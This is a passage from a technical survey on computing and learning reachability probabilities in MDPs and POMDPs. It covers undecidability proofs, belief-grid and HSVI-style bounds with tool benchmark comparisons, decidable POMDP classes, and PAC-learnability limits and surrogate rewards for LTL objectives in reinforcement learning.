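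The guarantee covers only the steps after the model has been prepared for interval iteration. The code that reads the model and collapses its end components was still unverified in 2025, and Hartmanns and colleagues suspect that mcsta's bug is in the collapsing step. A certificate for the original model removes the need to trust this code, because it can be checked regardless of how the solver found its numbers.

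## Computing reachability when the state is hidden

When the agent can see the state, a program can compute the maximum reachability probability to any precision without a discount factor. In a POMDP, where the state is hidden, a program can still compute discounted values to any precision, given enough time. But no algorithm can approximate the maximum undiscounted reachability probability in every POMDP, even with a large error tolerance. Tools can still compute useful bounds, and for some classes of POMDP the upper and lower bounds provably meet.

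### The Tiger problem

Tiger, a standard small POMDP that Kaelbling and colleagues used in 1998, shows how reachability changes when the state is hidden. A tiger is behind one of two doors, with equal probability. The agent can open a door or listen, and listening indicates the tiger's door correctly with probability 0.85. In the version used here, opening a door ends the game, and the agent reaches the target by opening the door without the tiger.

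An agent that opens a door at once succeeds with probability 0.5. If it listens until one door leads the other by three sounds, it succeeds with probability 0.995 after about 4.2 listens on average. Waiting for a lead of four raises the probability to 0.999 and takes about 5.7 listens. A larger lead always improves the probability of success and listening carries no penalty, so there is no best moment to stop. But an agent that listens forever never succeeds, because it never opens a door. The supremum of the reachability probability is therefore 1, but no policy attains it. In a finite MDP, some policy always attains the maximum.

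As a result, no policy here succeeds with probability exactly 1, but policies can get arbitrarily close to 1. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) summarises what algorithms can decide in general. An algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some policy reaches the target with probability 1, but none can decide for every POMDP whether policies get arbitrarily close to 1. Even the decidable question may take exponential time.

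In a second version of the game, the agent is deaf, so a listen is equally likely to point to either door. Listening is useless, and the maximum probability is 0.5.

### Why no algorithm works for every POMDP

*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves that no algorithm can approximate the maximum reachability probability of every POMDP. Fijalkow and colleagues trace the core of the result to 1989 work by Anne Condon and Richard Lipton. Even if the maximum is guaranteed to be either above 2/3 or below 1/3, no algorithm can always tell which. Always answering 0.5 keeps the error to at most 0.5, and no algorithm can guarantee a smaller fixed error.

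The proof uses probabilistic finite automata. Such an automaton reads a word letter by letter, and each letter moves it from its current state to a random next state. It accepts the word if it ends in a special state that it can never leave. The automaton becomes a POMDP if we treat the letters as actions and give all states the same observation. The agent then learns nothing from its observations, so its plan is a fixed sequence of actions, which is a word. The highest probability with which the automaton accepts any word therefore equals the maximum reachability probability of the POMDP.

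No algorithm can approximate this acceptance probability. The proof turns any computer program into an automaton that accepts some word with probability near 1 if the program halts, and accepts every word with probability near 0 if it doesn't. An algorithm that approximated acceptance probabilities could then decide whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

A program with a list of instructions and two counters that can grow without limit is enough. The word should contain a complete record of a halting run, repeated many times, with each counter written as a row of strokes after each instruction. The automaton can check only the instructions exactly, because it has finitely many states and a row can be longer than any number it can store.

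The automaton therefore compares rows with a randomized method that goes back to Rūsiņš Freivalds. To check whether two rows of n and m strokes are equal, it tosses a fair coin before each reading of the record to choose one of two tests. Both tests use random draws that succeed with a small probability p.

- **Test in favour.** The automaton draws one ticket for every stroke in both rows. If all of them win, it casts a vote for the record. This has probability pⁿ⁺ᵐ.
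- **Test against.** The automaton picks one of the two rows at random and draws two tickets for every stroke in it. If all of them win, it casts a vote against the record. This has probability (p²ⁿ + p²ᵐ)/2.

If both rows have n strokes, each vote has probability p²ⁿ. If the rows differ, the vote against is more than 1/(2p) times as likely as the vote in favour. With p = 0.1 and rows of 3 and 4 strokes, the probabilities are 0.0000001 in favour and about 0.0000005 against. A record contains many pairs of rows, and the automaton votes only if every ticket in the record wins. The probabilities for the pairs multiply, so one mismatch anywhere makes a vote against much more likely than a vote in favour.

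The automaton accepts at the first vote in favour and rejects after ten votes against. If the program halts, the word can repeat a correct record. Each vote is then equally likely to go either way, and the automaton rejects with probability 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.001. If the program never halts, every complete record contains an error. With p = 0.00001, each vote is in favour with probability below 0.00002, so the automaton accepts with probability below 0.0002.

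Discounting blocks this argument because the words are so long. With that p, all the tickets for a record containing a single pair of three-stroke rows win about once in 10³⁰ tests. At any ordinary discount factor, a reward that arrives so late is worth almost nothing. The discounted values for a halting and a non-halting program are then almost equal, so an algorithm can approximate them without distinguishing the two cases. At γ = 0.999, computing 4,603 steps ahead is enough to get within 0.01.

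### What remains possible

Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that even with discounting, no algorithm can always decide whether some policy's total exceeds a given threshold. A program can compute ever narrower intervals around the best discounted value. If that value differs from the threshold, some interval eventually excludes the threshold. If the two are equal, every interval contains the threshold and the program runs forever. This matters little to a user who accepts an error of 0.001.

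Without discounting, only the upper bound is difficult. For any k, a program can compute the best probability of reaching the target within k steps, which is a lower bound on the maximum over any number of steps. In Tiger, this lower bound is 0.5 for one step, 0.85 for two or three steps, and 0.939 for four. As Fijalkow and colleagues note, in every POMDP some finite-horizon policy comes within any chosen ε of the maximum, so the lower bounds rise to the true value. If a program could also compute upper bounds that always fall to the true value, it could run both computations until the bounds were within ε of each other. The undecidability result rules this out.

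The same limit can apply to systems whose models look fully visible. In *Quantitative Model Checking Revisited*, Giro and D'Argenio give an example in which one person tosses a coin and hides it, and another guesses the outcome. In an ordinary MDP of the two people, the policy can depend on the hidden coin, so the guess can be right with probability 1. If each person's choices may depend only on what that person can see, the maximum probability is 1/2. They proved that, under this restriction, no algorithm can approximate the maximum reachability probability for every system of several components.

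### Upper bounds from a grid of beliefs

A verifier often needs an upper bound on what an adversary can achieve. If the adversary is an intruder looking for a secret, an ordinary MDP is too pessimistic, because its policies can depend on the secret. *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (Bork, Junges and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a nine-state model. A policy that uses the hidden state reaches the bad state with probability 1. The best policy that uses only the current observation reaches it with probability 0.58, and one that also treats the first step differently reaches it with probability 0.64. Some policy achieves 0.65 and none achieves 0.7. Trying more policies could show that 0.65 is achievable, but could never show that 0.7 is not.

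PRISM computes an upper bound by replacing the infinite set of beliefs with a finite grid, an idea it takes from William Lovejoy. Like HSVI2's upper bound, the method relies on the fact that a mixture of two beliefs is never worth more than the same mixture of their values. Suppose the agent believes it is in state s₁ with probability 2/3 and in s₂ with probability 1/3, and the nearest grid points are (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2). The belief is a mixture of these points with weights 1/3 and 2/3, so

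V(2/3, 1/3) ≤ 1/3 · V(1, 0) + 2/3 · V(1/2, 1/2)

The tool therefore lets the agent jump to one of the two grid points at random, with these probabilities. In effect, the agent learns which grid point it is at. The grid points form a finite MDP, which the tool solves with the methods for visible states to get an upper bound on the maximum probability. PRISM then applies the policy from this MDP to the original POMDP, and the policy's success probability there is a lower bound.

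The belief grid grows quickly with the number of states that look alike. If all probabilities are multiples of 1/10, two such states need 11 grid points, while 14 need more than a million. This affects the results on Grid-av, a benchmark where a robot must avoid obstacles on a grid without seeing its position. For the 4 × 4 version, Ho and colleagues report that PRISM gave an interval of 0.21 to 1 with 15 beliefs, although the true value is 0.928. That number matches one belief for each of the 14 ordinary cells plus the starting belief. With so few beliefs, the calculation treats the agent as knowing its position after every move, so the upper bound is useless.

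### Unfolding beliefs and searching for controllers

Storm explores the belief MDP from the initial belief and stops at some beliefs, called cut-offs. The value it assumes at a cut-off determines whether the result is an upper or lower bound on the true value.

A tool that stops exploring at some belief can get an upper bound by assuming that the agent reaches the target from there with probability 1. For a tighter bound, it can take the maximum probability of reaching the target from each hidden state for an agent that sees the state, and average these probabilities, weighted by the belief. Exploration alone can go on forever because the beliefs may approach a limit without ever reaching it. The method of Bork and colleagues therefore combines cut-offs with grid points, and refines the approximation when the bound is too loose.

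For a lower bound, Storm assumes that from the cut-off onwards the agent follows a simple policy whose success probability has been computed beforehand. The agent could behave this way, so the maximum is at least as high. The bound is close to the maximum only if the simple policy is good or the exploration goes far enough.

PAYNT searches for a finite-state controller instead. Such a controller has a few memory states and chooses its next action and memory state from the current memory state and observation. A fixed controller turns the POMDP into a Markov chain. A model checker can compute the chain's reachability probability, which is a lower bound on the maximum. With two actions and three observations, there are 8 deterministic controllers with one memory state, 4,096 with two and about 10 million with three. PAYNT rules out whole families of controllers at once, but it still does poorly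 when a good policy needs a lot of memory. SAYNT alternates between PAYNT and Storm's unfolding so each can use the other's policies.

| Tool | Lower bound on the maximum | Upper bound on the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | policy from the grid, tested on the POMDP | value of the grid model |
| Storm | unfolding, with a known policy at the cut-offs | unfolding, with visible-state values and grid points |
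| PAYNT | best controller found | none |
| SAYNT | best policy found by either method | none |

If the question asks for a minimum probability, the sides swap, and any particular controller gives an upper bound.

PRISM, Storm and PAYNT took part in the POMDP category of the 2023 QComp tool comparison. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that this category used only 3 benchmarks, compared with 66 for queries with several objectives and 229 for state-space exploration. They say tool support for advanced models such as POMDPs is in its infancy. Three benchmarks are too few to rank tools that compute different things.

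### HSVI2 at γ = 1

HSVI2 keeps both lower and upper bounds on the value, so it seems a natural starting point for reachability. Its search follows the action with the highest upper bound and the observation with the largest weighted gap between the bounds. With γ = 1, its tolerance no longer grows with depth, so a trial can run forever.

Tiger shows this. Before the first trial, the upper bound of listening is 1, because an agent that could see the tiger would always win. The lower bound is the probability of success if the agent opens a door now. At the starting belief (0.5, 0.5), listening has the higher upper bound, so the search listens. The belief becomes (0.85, 0.15), where the search listens again. A second sound from the same door has probability 0.745 and leads to a belief with a gap of 0.03. A sound from the other door has probability 0.255 and returns the belief to (0.5, 0.5),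 where the gap is 0.5. Weighted by probability, the second gap is more than five times the first, so the search goes back to the starting belief. It repeats these two steps forever and never updates a bound, because HSVI2 updates bounds on the way back from the end of a trial, and this trial never ends.

In the deaf version, updating wouldn't help either, because every listen leaves the belief at (0.5, 0.5). The upper bound stays at 1, although the true value is 0.5. This is the end-component problem from fully observed MDPs, with beliefs instead of states. If opening the right door gave an immediate reward of 1 and γ were 0.95, each update would lower the bound for listening by 5 percent. After 14 updates it would be below 0.5, and the search would open a door.

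Loops also prevent the search from correcting its choice of action, because several actions can keep the same upper bound. Ho and colleagues give an example in which the search always chooses an action that leads back to beliefs it has already visited and never explores the belief that would lower the bound.

### HSVI-RP

The solver of Ho and colleagues, called HSVI-RP, changes HSVI2 in ways that address each of these failures.

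1. It starts the lower bound with policies that repeat one action for a limited number of steps, because the usual formula divides by 1 − γ. The starting upper bound assumes a visible state.
2. It limits the depth of each trial and raises the limit when the bounds stop improving. A trial also ends when its gap is small compared with the gap at the initial belief.
3. Among actions whose upper bounds are nearly equal, it prefers those it has tried less often. It also favours beliefs that it has visited less often, and avoids beliefs that it has already visited in the same trial.
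4. If a trial reaches a belief that is already stored, HSVI-RP links to the stored belief. The beliefs thus form a graph with loops instead of an endless tree.
5. At regular intervals, it recomputes all the upper bounds on this graph.

In the last step, the program keeps the upper bounds of beliefs on the frontier, which it hasn't explored. It resets the upper bounds of all other beliefs to their lower bounds and runs value iteration upwards from there. This converges to the smallest solution of the equations, so it avoids the false solutions that trap HSVI2. In the deaf Tiger game, the graph contains the starting belief and the two endings. The upper bound of the starting belief immediately drops from 1 to 0.5, which equals the lower bound.

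The soundness proof assumes that this value iteration has converged. If the program stops when the values barely change, the result may not be a true upper bound. Interval iteration or optimistic value iteration would avoid this.

Ho and colleagues compared HSVI-RP with the other tools on eleven benchmarks, with a limit of two hours each. In the Drone benchmark below, an agent must avoid a moving obstacle that it can see only at close range. In Refuel, a vehicle with limited energy crosses a grid without seeing its own position. The column for Storm's upper bound gives results from the method of Bork and colleagues.

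| Benchmark | PRISM | PAYNT, lower | SAYNT, lower | Storm, upper | HSVI-RP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-av 4 | 0.21 to 1 | 0.928 | 0.928 | 0.984 | 0.928 |
| Grid-av 20 | no result | 0.524 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.782 to 0.783 |
| Drone 4-1 | no result | 0.869 | 0.890 | 0.942 | 0.884 to 0.957 |
| Refuel6 | 0.67 to 0.72 | 0.672 | 0.672 | 0.687 | 0.672 |
| Refuel8 | no result | 0.445 | 0.445 | 0.509 | 0.445 to 0.446 |
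| Refuel20 | no result | 0.018 | 0.204 | 0.999 | 0.328 to 0.999 |

On Grid-av 20, HSVI-RP needed 33 seconds and about 12,000 beliefs, while SAYNT took 33 minutes to find a policy that succeeds with probability 0.667. On the smaller Refuel problems, SAYNT also found nearly optimal policies, but it ran until the time limit because it had no upper bound for determining when to stop.

Refuel20, with 6,834 states, shows the limits of the method. HSVI-RP found a better policy than any other tool, but its upper bound of 0.999 is hardly better than the trivial bound of 1, so the policy may be nearly optimal or far from it. Ho and colleagues name two bottlenecks, which are repeatedly recomputing upper bounds and performing updates with many α-vectors in deep trials.

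These numbers all bound the same quantity, so a user can combine results from different tools. For Drone 4-1, SAYNT's lower bound and Storm's upper bound together give an interval of 0.890 to 0.942, which is narrower than the one from HSVI-RP.

Ho and colleagues prove that the lower bound converges to the maximum if some optimal policy needs only finite memory. This condition is probably stronger than necessary, because the trials eventually cover all beliefs reachable within any given number of steps, and in every POMDP the best probability of reaching the goal within k steps rises to the maximum as k grows. They prove that the upper bound is always valid but not that it converges, and they note that on some problems it can't converge without infinitely many beliefs. The undecidability result implies that a better algorithm could make such failures rarer but couldn't eliminate them.

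### When every step has a cost

*Goal-HSVI* (Horák, Bošanský and Chatterjee, 2018) adapts HSVI2 to a different undiscounted objective, minimizing the expected cost of reaching a goal. The algorithm has a full convergence guarantee, but it assumes that every step before the goal has a positive cost and that the goal is reachable from every state.

HSVI2 fails on this objective too, sometimes without repeating any belief. In one example, the agent can wait at a cost of 1 or finish at an expected cost of about 50. The optimistic estimate for waiting starts at 6 and falls as the belief changes, so the search always chooses to wait and the trial never ends. Merging repeated beliefs wouldn't stop the trial, because each wait produces a new belief.

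Goal-HSVI makes three changes. It computes its starting policy value from an agent that chooses actions at random, since an agent that repeats one action may never reach the goal. It records which sequences of actions and observations it has fully explored and doesn't explore them again. It also limits the length of a trial to

(C / c) · (C − ηε) / ((1 − η)ε)

steps, where C bounds the expected cost of the random policy, c is the smallest cost of a step, and η is a setting between 0 and 1.

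The positive costs make this limit possible. The best policy costs at most C on average. If it is still running after k steps with probability q, its expected cost is at least q · k · c, so q ≤ C/(kc). With C = 100, c = 1, ε = 1 and η = 0.5, the limit is 19,900 steps, and the probability that the best policy is still running then is at most about 0.005. Finishing from there with random actions costs at most 100 on average, which adds at most about 0.5 to the expected cost. Positive costs therefore limit how much the distant future can matter, as a discount factor does.

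Reachability has no such costs. An agent can listen a million times in Tiger without penalty, so a good run can be arbitrarily long. The cost objective is also no use on a problem like Grid-av 20, where even the best policy fails about 22 percent of the time, so every policy has an infinite expected cost.

One could convert reachability to a cost problem by adding an action that gives up at a cost of 1 and charging a small cost c for every step taken with any other action. The lowest expected cost is then roughly the probability of failure plus c times the expected number of steps. But c must be small enough that the step costs don't distort the choice of policy, and choosing it is as hard as choosing γ. No general method for choosing c can exist, because it would make reachability approximable in every POMDP, which is impossible.

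### Classes of POMDP that algorithms can handle

A POMDP is easy to handle in principle if the agent can hold only finitely many beliefs, since the belief MDP is then an ordinary finite MDP. POMDPs without loops have this property, although the number of beliefs can be exponential. Recent work has found larger classes of POMDPs for which a program can approximate the reachability probability even though infinitely many beliefs are possible.

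Fijalkow and colleagues introduced **posterior-deterministic POMDPs** in 2026. In these models, the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. An agent that knows the state once therefore knows it forever, and the number of states it considers possible never grows. Tiger belongs to this class because the tiger doesn't move. So does a treatment problem in which the doctor sees the patient's condition but doesn't know which of several known types the patient is, as long as the type never changes. The four-cell corridor doesn't belong, because a robot that knows its cell can't tell whether its next move succeeded.

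The algorithm builds a tree of beliefs from the initial belief and applies three operations where simple exploration would never end. Two of these operations concern sets of possible states in which the agent can remain forever. These are end components of a finite MDP built from such sets.

- **Split.** If the observations inside such a component have different probabilities in different states, the agent can stay until it is almost sure which state it is in. The value is then the same as if it already knew. In Tiger, this gives 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 1 = 1 in a single step, although no finite number of listens gives certainty.
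- **Exit.** If the observations don't distinguish the states, staying teaches the agent nothing, and only finitely many beliefs are possible inside the component. The value is that of the best way out. In the deaf game, the ways out are opening the left or the right door, and both are worth 0.5.
- **Cut.** Outside these components, a state can become ever less likely without its probability reaching 0. For example, a faulty lamp might flicker with probability 0.1 per step, while a good one never does. After 64 steps without a flicker, an initial probability of 0.5 that the lamp is faulty has fallen to about 0.001. The algorithm removes any probability below a threshold, which it sets so that all the removals together change the value by at most half the permitted error.

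Fijalkow and colleagues prove that the resulting lower and upper bounds converge to within any chosen error of each other. Their bound on the running time is triply exponential in the input size, so the theorem shows that an algorithm exists but does not provide a practical one.

In a **revealing POMDP**, whenever the agent enters a state, there is some positive probability that it is told exactly which state it is in. For example, a robot might be unable to see its position normally but get a satellite fix in 1 percent of its steps. The corridor with such a fix is revealing but not posterior-deterministic, and Tiger is the reverse.

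Asadi and colleagues show that an algorithm can approximate the reachability probability of these models in exponential time. They prove that some optimal policy has at least a fixed probability q of ending the problem within each block of n steps. The problem ends when it becomes certain that the target has been reached or is out of reach. After j blocks, the chance that the problem is still open is at most (1 − q)ʲ. This bound shrinks geometrically, as a discount would, so a finite number of steps is enough for any chosen precision. The result also covers all requirements that can be written in LTL, and for each of these some policy attains the maximum.

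Fijalkow and colleagues report that the value of a safety objective, which is to avoid a set of bad states forever, can be approximated in every POMDP. The best probability of staying safe for k steps is computable and gives an upper bound, which falls to the best probability of staying safe forever as k grows. For lower bounds, a program can search for sets of possible states from which some policy is certain to stay safe, then compute how likely the agent is to reach a belief that puts nearly all its probability on such a set.

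The highest probability of avoiding a crash is 1 minus the lowest probability of ever crashing. A designer can therefore approximate how safe the best controller for a robot with poor sensors would be. A verifier who wants to know how likely a crash is under the worst policy that sees only the same sensor readings needs the maximum probability of crashing, which no algorithm can approximate for every POMDP.

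## Learning to reach a goal without a model

The methods for MDPs and POMDPs described so far require known transition probabilities. A reinforcement learning agent usually knows only which states and actions exist, and has to learn the rest by acting. Undiscounted objectives are sensitive to tiny changes in the probabilities, and learning makes this much more serious, because an error too small for the agent to detect can change a reachability probability from 0 to 1.

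### The jump at zero

Suppose a state has one action, which leads to the goal with probability p and otherwise stays put. If p is positive, the run reaches the goal eventually with probability 1, however small p is. If p is 0, it never does. The discounted value v satisfies v = γ(p + (1 − p)v), so

v = γp / (1 − γ(1 − p))

This falls smoothly to 0 as p does.

| p | Probability of ever reaching the goal | Discounted value at γ = 0.99 | Chance of staying put a million times in a row |
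|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.497 | practically 0 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0098 | practically 0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.37 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 0.0000001 | 0.999 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose an action reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent in the same state. An agent that has tried it a million times without reaching the goal can't tell p = 10⁻⁹ from p = 0. With discounting this hardly matters, since both values are practically 0. Without discounting, the probability of eventually reaching the goal by repeating the action is 1 if p = 10⁻⁹ and 0 if p = 0. Taking more samples doesn't remove the problem, because it recurs at a smaller p.

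With a second action, the agent can also end up with the wrong policy. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses a pair of MDPs. In the first, action 1 leads from the starting state to the goal with probability p, and action 2 leads to a trap with probability p. Otherwise, the agent stays where it is. The second MDP is the same except that the two actions swap roles. In both MDPs, the best policy reaches the goal with probability 1.

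Until the agent first leaves the starting state, its observations are the same in both MDPs. Any policy that succeeds with probability x in one succeeds with probability 1 − x in the other, so the agent can only guess. To find a good policy with probability at least 1 − δ in both MDPs, it needs at least

N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1 this is about 1,600 samples at p = 0.001 and 1.6 million at p = 10⁻⁶. No fixed number is enough for every p.

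### Which formulas an agent can learn

The usual standard for a learning guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). The user picks an error ε and a failure probability δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm must return a policy whose value is within ε of the optimum. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

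Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed H, the first H steps of every run determine whether the run satisfies it. `F<=100 goal` is finitary, but `F goal` and `G safe` are not. Non-finitary formulas are not PAC-learnable even if the agent can sample any action in any state without travelling there.

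The proof extends the pair of MDPs to every formula that isn't finitary. Each such formula has some run on which no finite number of steps settles whether the formula holds. For example, a run that never reaches the goal violates `F goal`, but at every step it could still satisfy it. Yang and colleagues build the two MDPs so that the agent repeats the undecided part of such a run until it leaves the starting region, and how it leaves determines whether the formula holds. To show that finitary formulas can be learned, they turn each one into a finite-horizon reward problem, which known algorithms can learn with a PAC guarantee.

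They also ran existing LTL learning algorithms on the pair of MDPs, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. The chance of learning a good policy rose towards 1 with more samples, but the number needed for a 90 percent chance grew steeply as p fell, so a user who doesn't know p can't tell how many samples are enough.

### Why no fixed reward works

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no PAC algorithm exists for safety, and their proof carries over to reachability. Much of their paper concerns the common shortcut of translating a specification into rewards and running an ordinary algorithm. The designer has to choose the rewards and the discount factor γ without knowing the transition probabilities, and the result should be right whatever those probabilities are.

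Without knowing the transition probabilities, one cannot choose a discounted reward that guarantees the best policy for it also maximizes the probability of reaching a goal, even if the rewards depend on the whole history. The proof uses a model much like the following one. The agent chooses between a gamble, which reaches the goal at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise a dead end, and a waiting room, from which it moves to the goal with probability p at each step. If p is 0, the gamble is better, so a correct reward must give it a higher value. Discounted values change continuously with p, so the gamble still has the higher value at some tiny positive p. But the waiting room is better for any positive p, because it leads to the goal with certainty.

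The long-run average objective avoids this because it can express reachability exactly for any p. It doesn't make learning easier, since the average is also discontinuous at p = 0, and Alur and colleagues conclude that no PAC algorithm exists for average rewards either.

Another of their theorems is about robustness, which means that a policy computed from a slightly wrong model is still nearly optimal in the true one. Discounted reward objectives are robust in this sense, but safety objectives aren't. Suppose a robot on a ledge can stay or jump. If it stays, it falls with probability δ at each step, and if it jumps, it survives with probability δ and is then permanently safe. When δ is 0, the robot should stay. When δ is 10⁻⁹, staying forever means eventually falling, so the policy with the highest probability of permanent safety is to jump at once, even though the jump kills the robot 999,999,999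 times in a billion. An agent that estimates δ as 10⁻⁹ when it is really 0 would therefore jump off a perfectly safe ledge. Adding a time limit to the safety requirement would avoid this problem.

Changing the model along with the reward doesn't help either if the new model simulates at most a bounded number of the original system's steps at a time. Alur and colleagues prove that no such translation from safety to discounted rewards can guarantee that nearly optimal policies for the new problem are nearly optimal for the original one.

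These theorems cover the worst case over all MDPs. Alur and colleagues say that existing algorithms do well in practice, and suggest that realistic MDPs may have structure that makes learning possible.

### Surrogate rewards

The most common workaround replaces the single reward for all systems with a family of rewards that becomes correct as a parameter approaches 1. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) first combines the system with an automaton for the formula, as a model checker does. The automaton accepts a run that takes accepting transitions infinitely often.

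A reward of 1 per accepting transition can favor the wrong policy. For example, one policy might make an accepting transition every ten steps in every run, while another makes one at every step in half its runs and none in the other half. The first satisfies the formula with probability 1 but earns an average of 0.1 per step, while the second satisfies it with probability 0.5 and earns an average of 0.5.

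Hahn and colleagues instead add a sink state and redirect every accepting transition to it with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is slightly below 1. The agent maximises the probability of reaching the sink. A run that would make infinitely many accepting transitions reaches the sink with probability 1, however rare those transitions are. A run that would make only k of them reaches it with probability 1 − ζᵏ, which is at most k(1 − ζ). For k = 20, the error 1 − ζᵏ is 0.18 at ζ = 0.99 and 0.02 at ζ = 0.999.

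They prove that the best policy for this surrogate also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula once ζ is above some threshold. ζ is high enough when (1 − ζ) · f is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, where f bounds the expected number of accepting transitions that a run makes before it settles down. With f = 20 and a gap of 0.1, any ζ above 0.995 works, but neither number is available to the agent. If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, every ζ works in theory.

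In the experiments, the agent found the maximum probability on all 21 small models, the largest of which had 122 states, and a model checker confirmed the results. The maximum was 1 on 19 of the models, and theory allows any ζ in that case, so only two models tested the harder case of a maximum below 1.

The agent reaches the sink rarely and late, so learning needs long episodes. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) proposes giving part of the reward earlier. The resulting objective is equivalent to a discounted sum that applies the discount only at steps that earn a reward.

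Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use two discount factors. An accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ_B and discounts the future by γ_B. Every other state gives nothing and discounts by γ, which must be much closer to 1. A run that visits accepting states forever, with n other states between visits, then has the value

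(1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B γⁿ)

counted from an accepting state. With their settings of γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, this is 0.99 for n = 10 but only 0.50 for n = 1,000, although both runs satisfy the formula. As both factors approach 1 in the right proportion, the value of every policy tends to its true probability of satisfying the formula, and above some threshold the best policy is the right one.

Bozkurt and colleagues also explain why an agent can't simply set γ to 1. They use Q-learning, a standard algorithm that stores a value for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the value of the action just taken a little towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If all the values start at 1 and there is no discounting, Q-learning may never lower any of them. This is the same problem as the false solutions in end components.

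Their tests used a simulated robot that moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips sideways otherwise. In one task it had to reach a safe place without entering an unsafe cell, and in the other it had to keep checking on a baby, return to its charger, and alert an adult if the baby woke up. After 100,000 episodes the robot had learned suitable policies for both. The tasks had only 80 and 940 states, including the automaton's memory.

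Neither method needs to know the transition probabilities, but both have a parameter that must exceed a threshold that depends on them. Users pick a large value and hope it is large enough. The algorithm in a 2026 thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, keeps this kind of parameter but learns more from each sample. Because the automaton is known, the algorithm can work out from one real step what would have happened from other automaton states, and learn from those imagined steps too.

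### Knowing one number in advance

PAC guarantees become possible again if the user can supply a suitable fact about the system, such as a lower bound p_min on the non-zero transition probabilities. If an agent tries an action m times, the chance that it never sees a particular possible outcome is at most (1 − p_min)ᵐ. For p_min = 0.001, about 6,900 tries bring this chance down to 0.001. The agent can then be fairly sure which transitions exist, so it can find the end components and collapse them.

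The agent can also compute bounds from its estimates. Suppose it has tried an action 1,000 times, reaching the goal 900 times and a dead end 100 times. With 99 percent confidence, each estimated probability is within about 0.05 of the true value. The agent lowers both estimates by that amount, to 0.85 and 0.05, and leaves the remaining 0.10 unassigned. Treating the unassigned part as failure gives a lower bound of 0.85 on the probability of reaching the goal, and treating it as success gives an upper bound of 0.95. Interval iteration can use such bounds across the whole model.

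A bound on the average time to the goal also makes learning possible. Suppose successful runs of the best policy take at most L steps on average. Then at most a fraction L/k of them take more than k steps, so cutting every run off after L/ε steps lowers the probability of success by at most ε. For L = 100 and ε = 0.01, the agent only has to learn a 10,000-step problem, which is finitary. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) uses this average, called the expected conditional distance, for turn-based games.

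An engineer may be able to supply p_min or L for a machine with a known mechanism, but either number would be a guess for a robot in an unfamiliar building. If the guess is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds, and the user gets no warning of this.

### Guarantees that hold only in the limit

Without such knowledge, an algorithm can still find the best policy eventually, though it can't tell the user when it has done so. In their 2021 paper, Alur and colleagues left open whether this was possible for all of LTL. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) solved this problem by translating formulas into long-run average rewards.

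A reward that depends only on the current transition isn't enough for this. Suppose a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. A single visit doesn't affect the long-run average, so a car that visits once and then drives around forever has the same average as a car that never visits. The translation therefore uses a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks what has happened and sets the reward based on it. The machine has to give higher reward to runs that settle in an accepting end component, but a reward of 1 for being in one would be wrong, since the agent might stay in a part of it that doesn't satisfy the formula. So the machine gives a long-run average of 1 only to runs that settle in a minimal accepting component, with a single action in each state.

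The algorithm maximises the average by approximately solving a sequence of discounted problems with γ approaching 1, a method that relies on Blackwell optimality. The agent needs no prior knowledge of the probabilities, not even which ones are zero. The paper contains no experiments. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) continues the work on average rewards for tasks that never end.

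*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) achieves the same result without rewards. Its algorithm guesses p_min and lowers the guess in stages. In stage k, it assumes p_min is 1/2ᵏ and gathers enough samples to find a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best, with a failure probability of at most 1/2ᵏ.

Suppose the true p_min is 0.001 and the second-best policy is 0.01 worse than the best. From stage 10 on, the guess for p_min is low enough and the permitted error is smaller than the gap, so a stage that succeeds returns an exactly optimal policy. The probability that at least one of these stages fails is at most 1/2¹⁰ + 1/2¹¹ + …, or about 0.002. Because the failure probabilities of all stages have a finite sum, with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail and the algorithm eventually returns only optimal policies.

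Optimal policies appeared quickly in tests on standard benchmarks. But a user who stops at stage 8 in this example gets no warning that the guess was still too high. Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can give such a warning for every system.

### Safety in control theory

Control engineers face a similar difficulty when they compute from which states a robot or an aircraft can stay safe. They give each state x a number ℓ(x), which is positive if the state is a failure and negative if it isn't. The safety value V(x) of a policy is the largest ℓ along the run, so a positive value means that the run fails at some point. With x′ as the next state, the value satisfies

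V(x) = max{ℓ(x), V(x′)}

If x leads back to itself, any number above ℓ(x) is also a solution, so the update isn't a contraction. In 2019, Jaime Fisac and colleagues introduced the discounted safety Bellman equation, which *λ-Reachability* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, gives as

V(x) = (1 − γ) ℓ(x) + γ max{ℓ(x), V(x′)}

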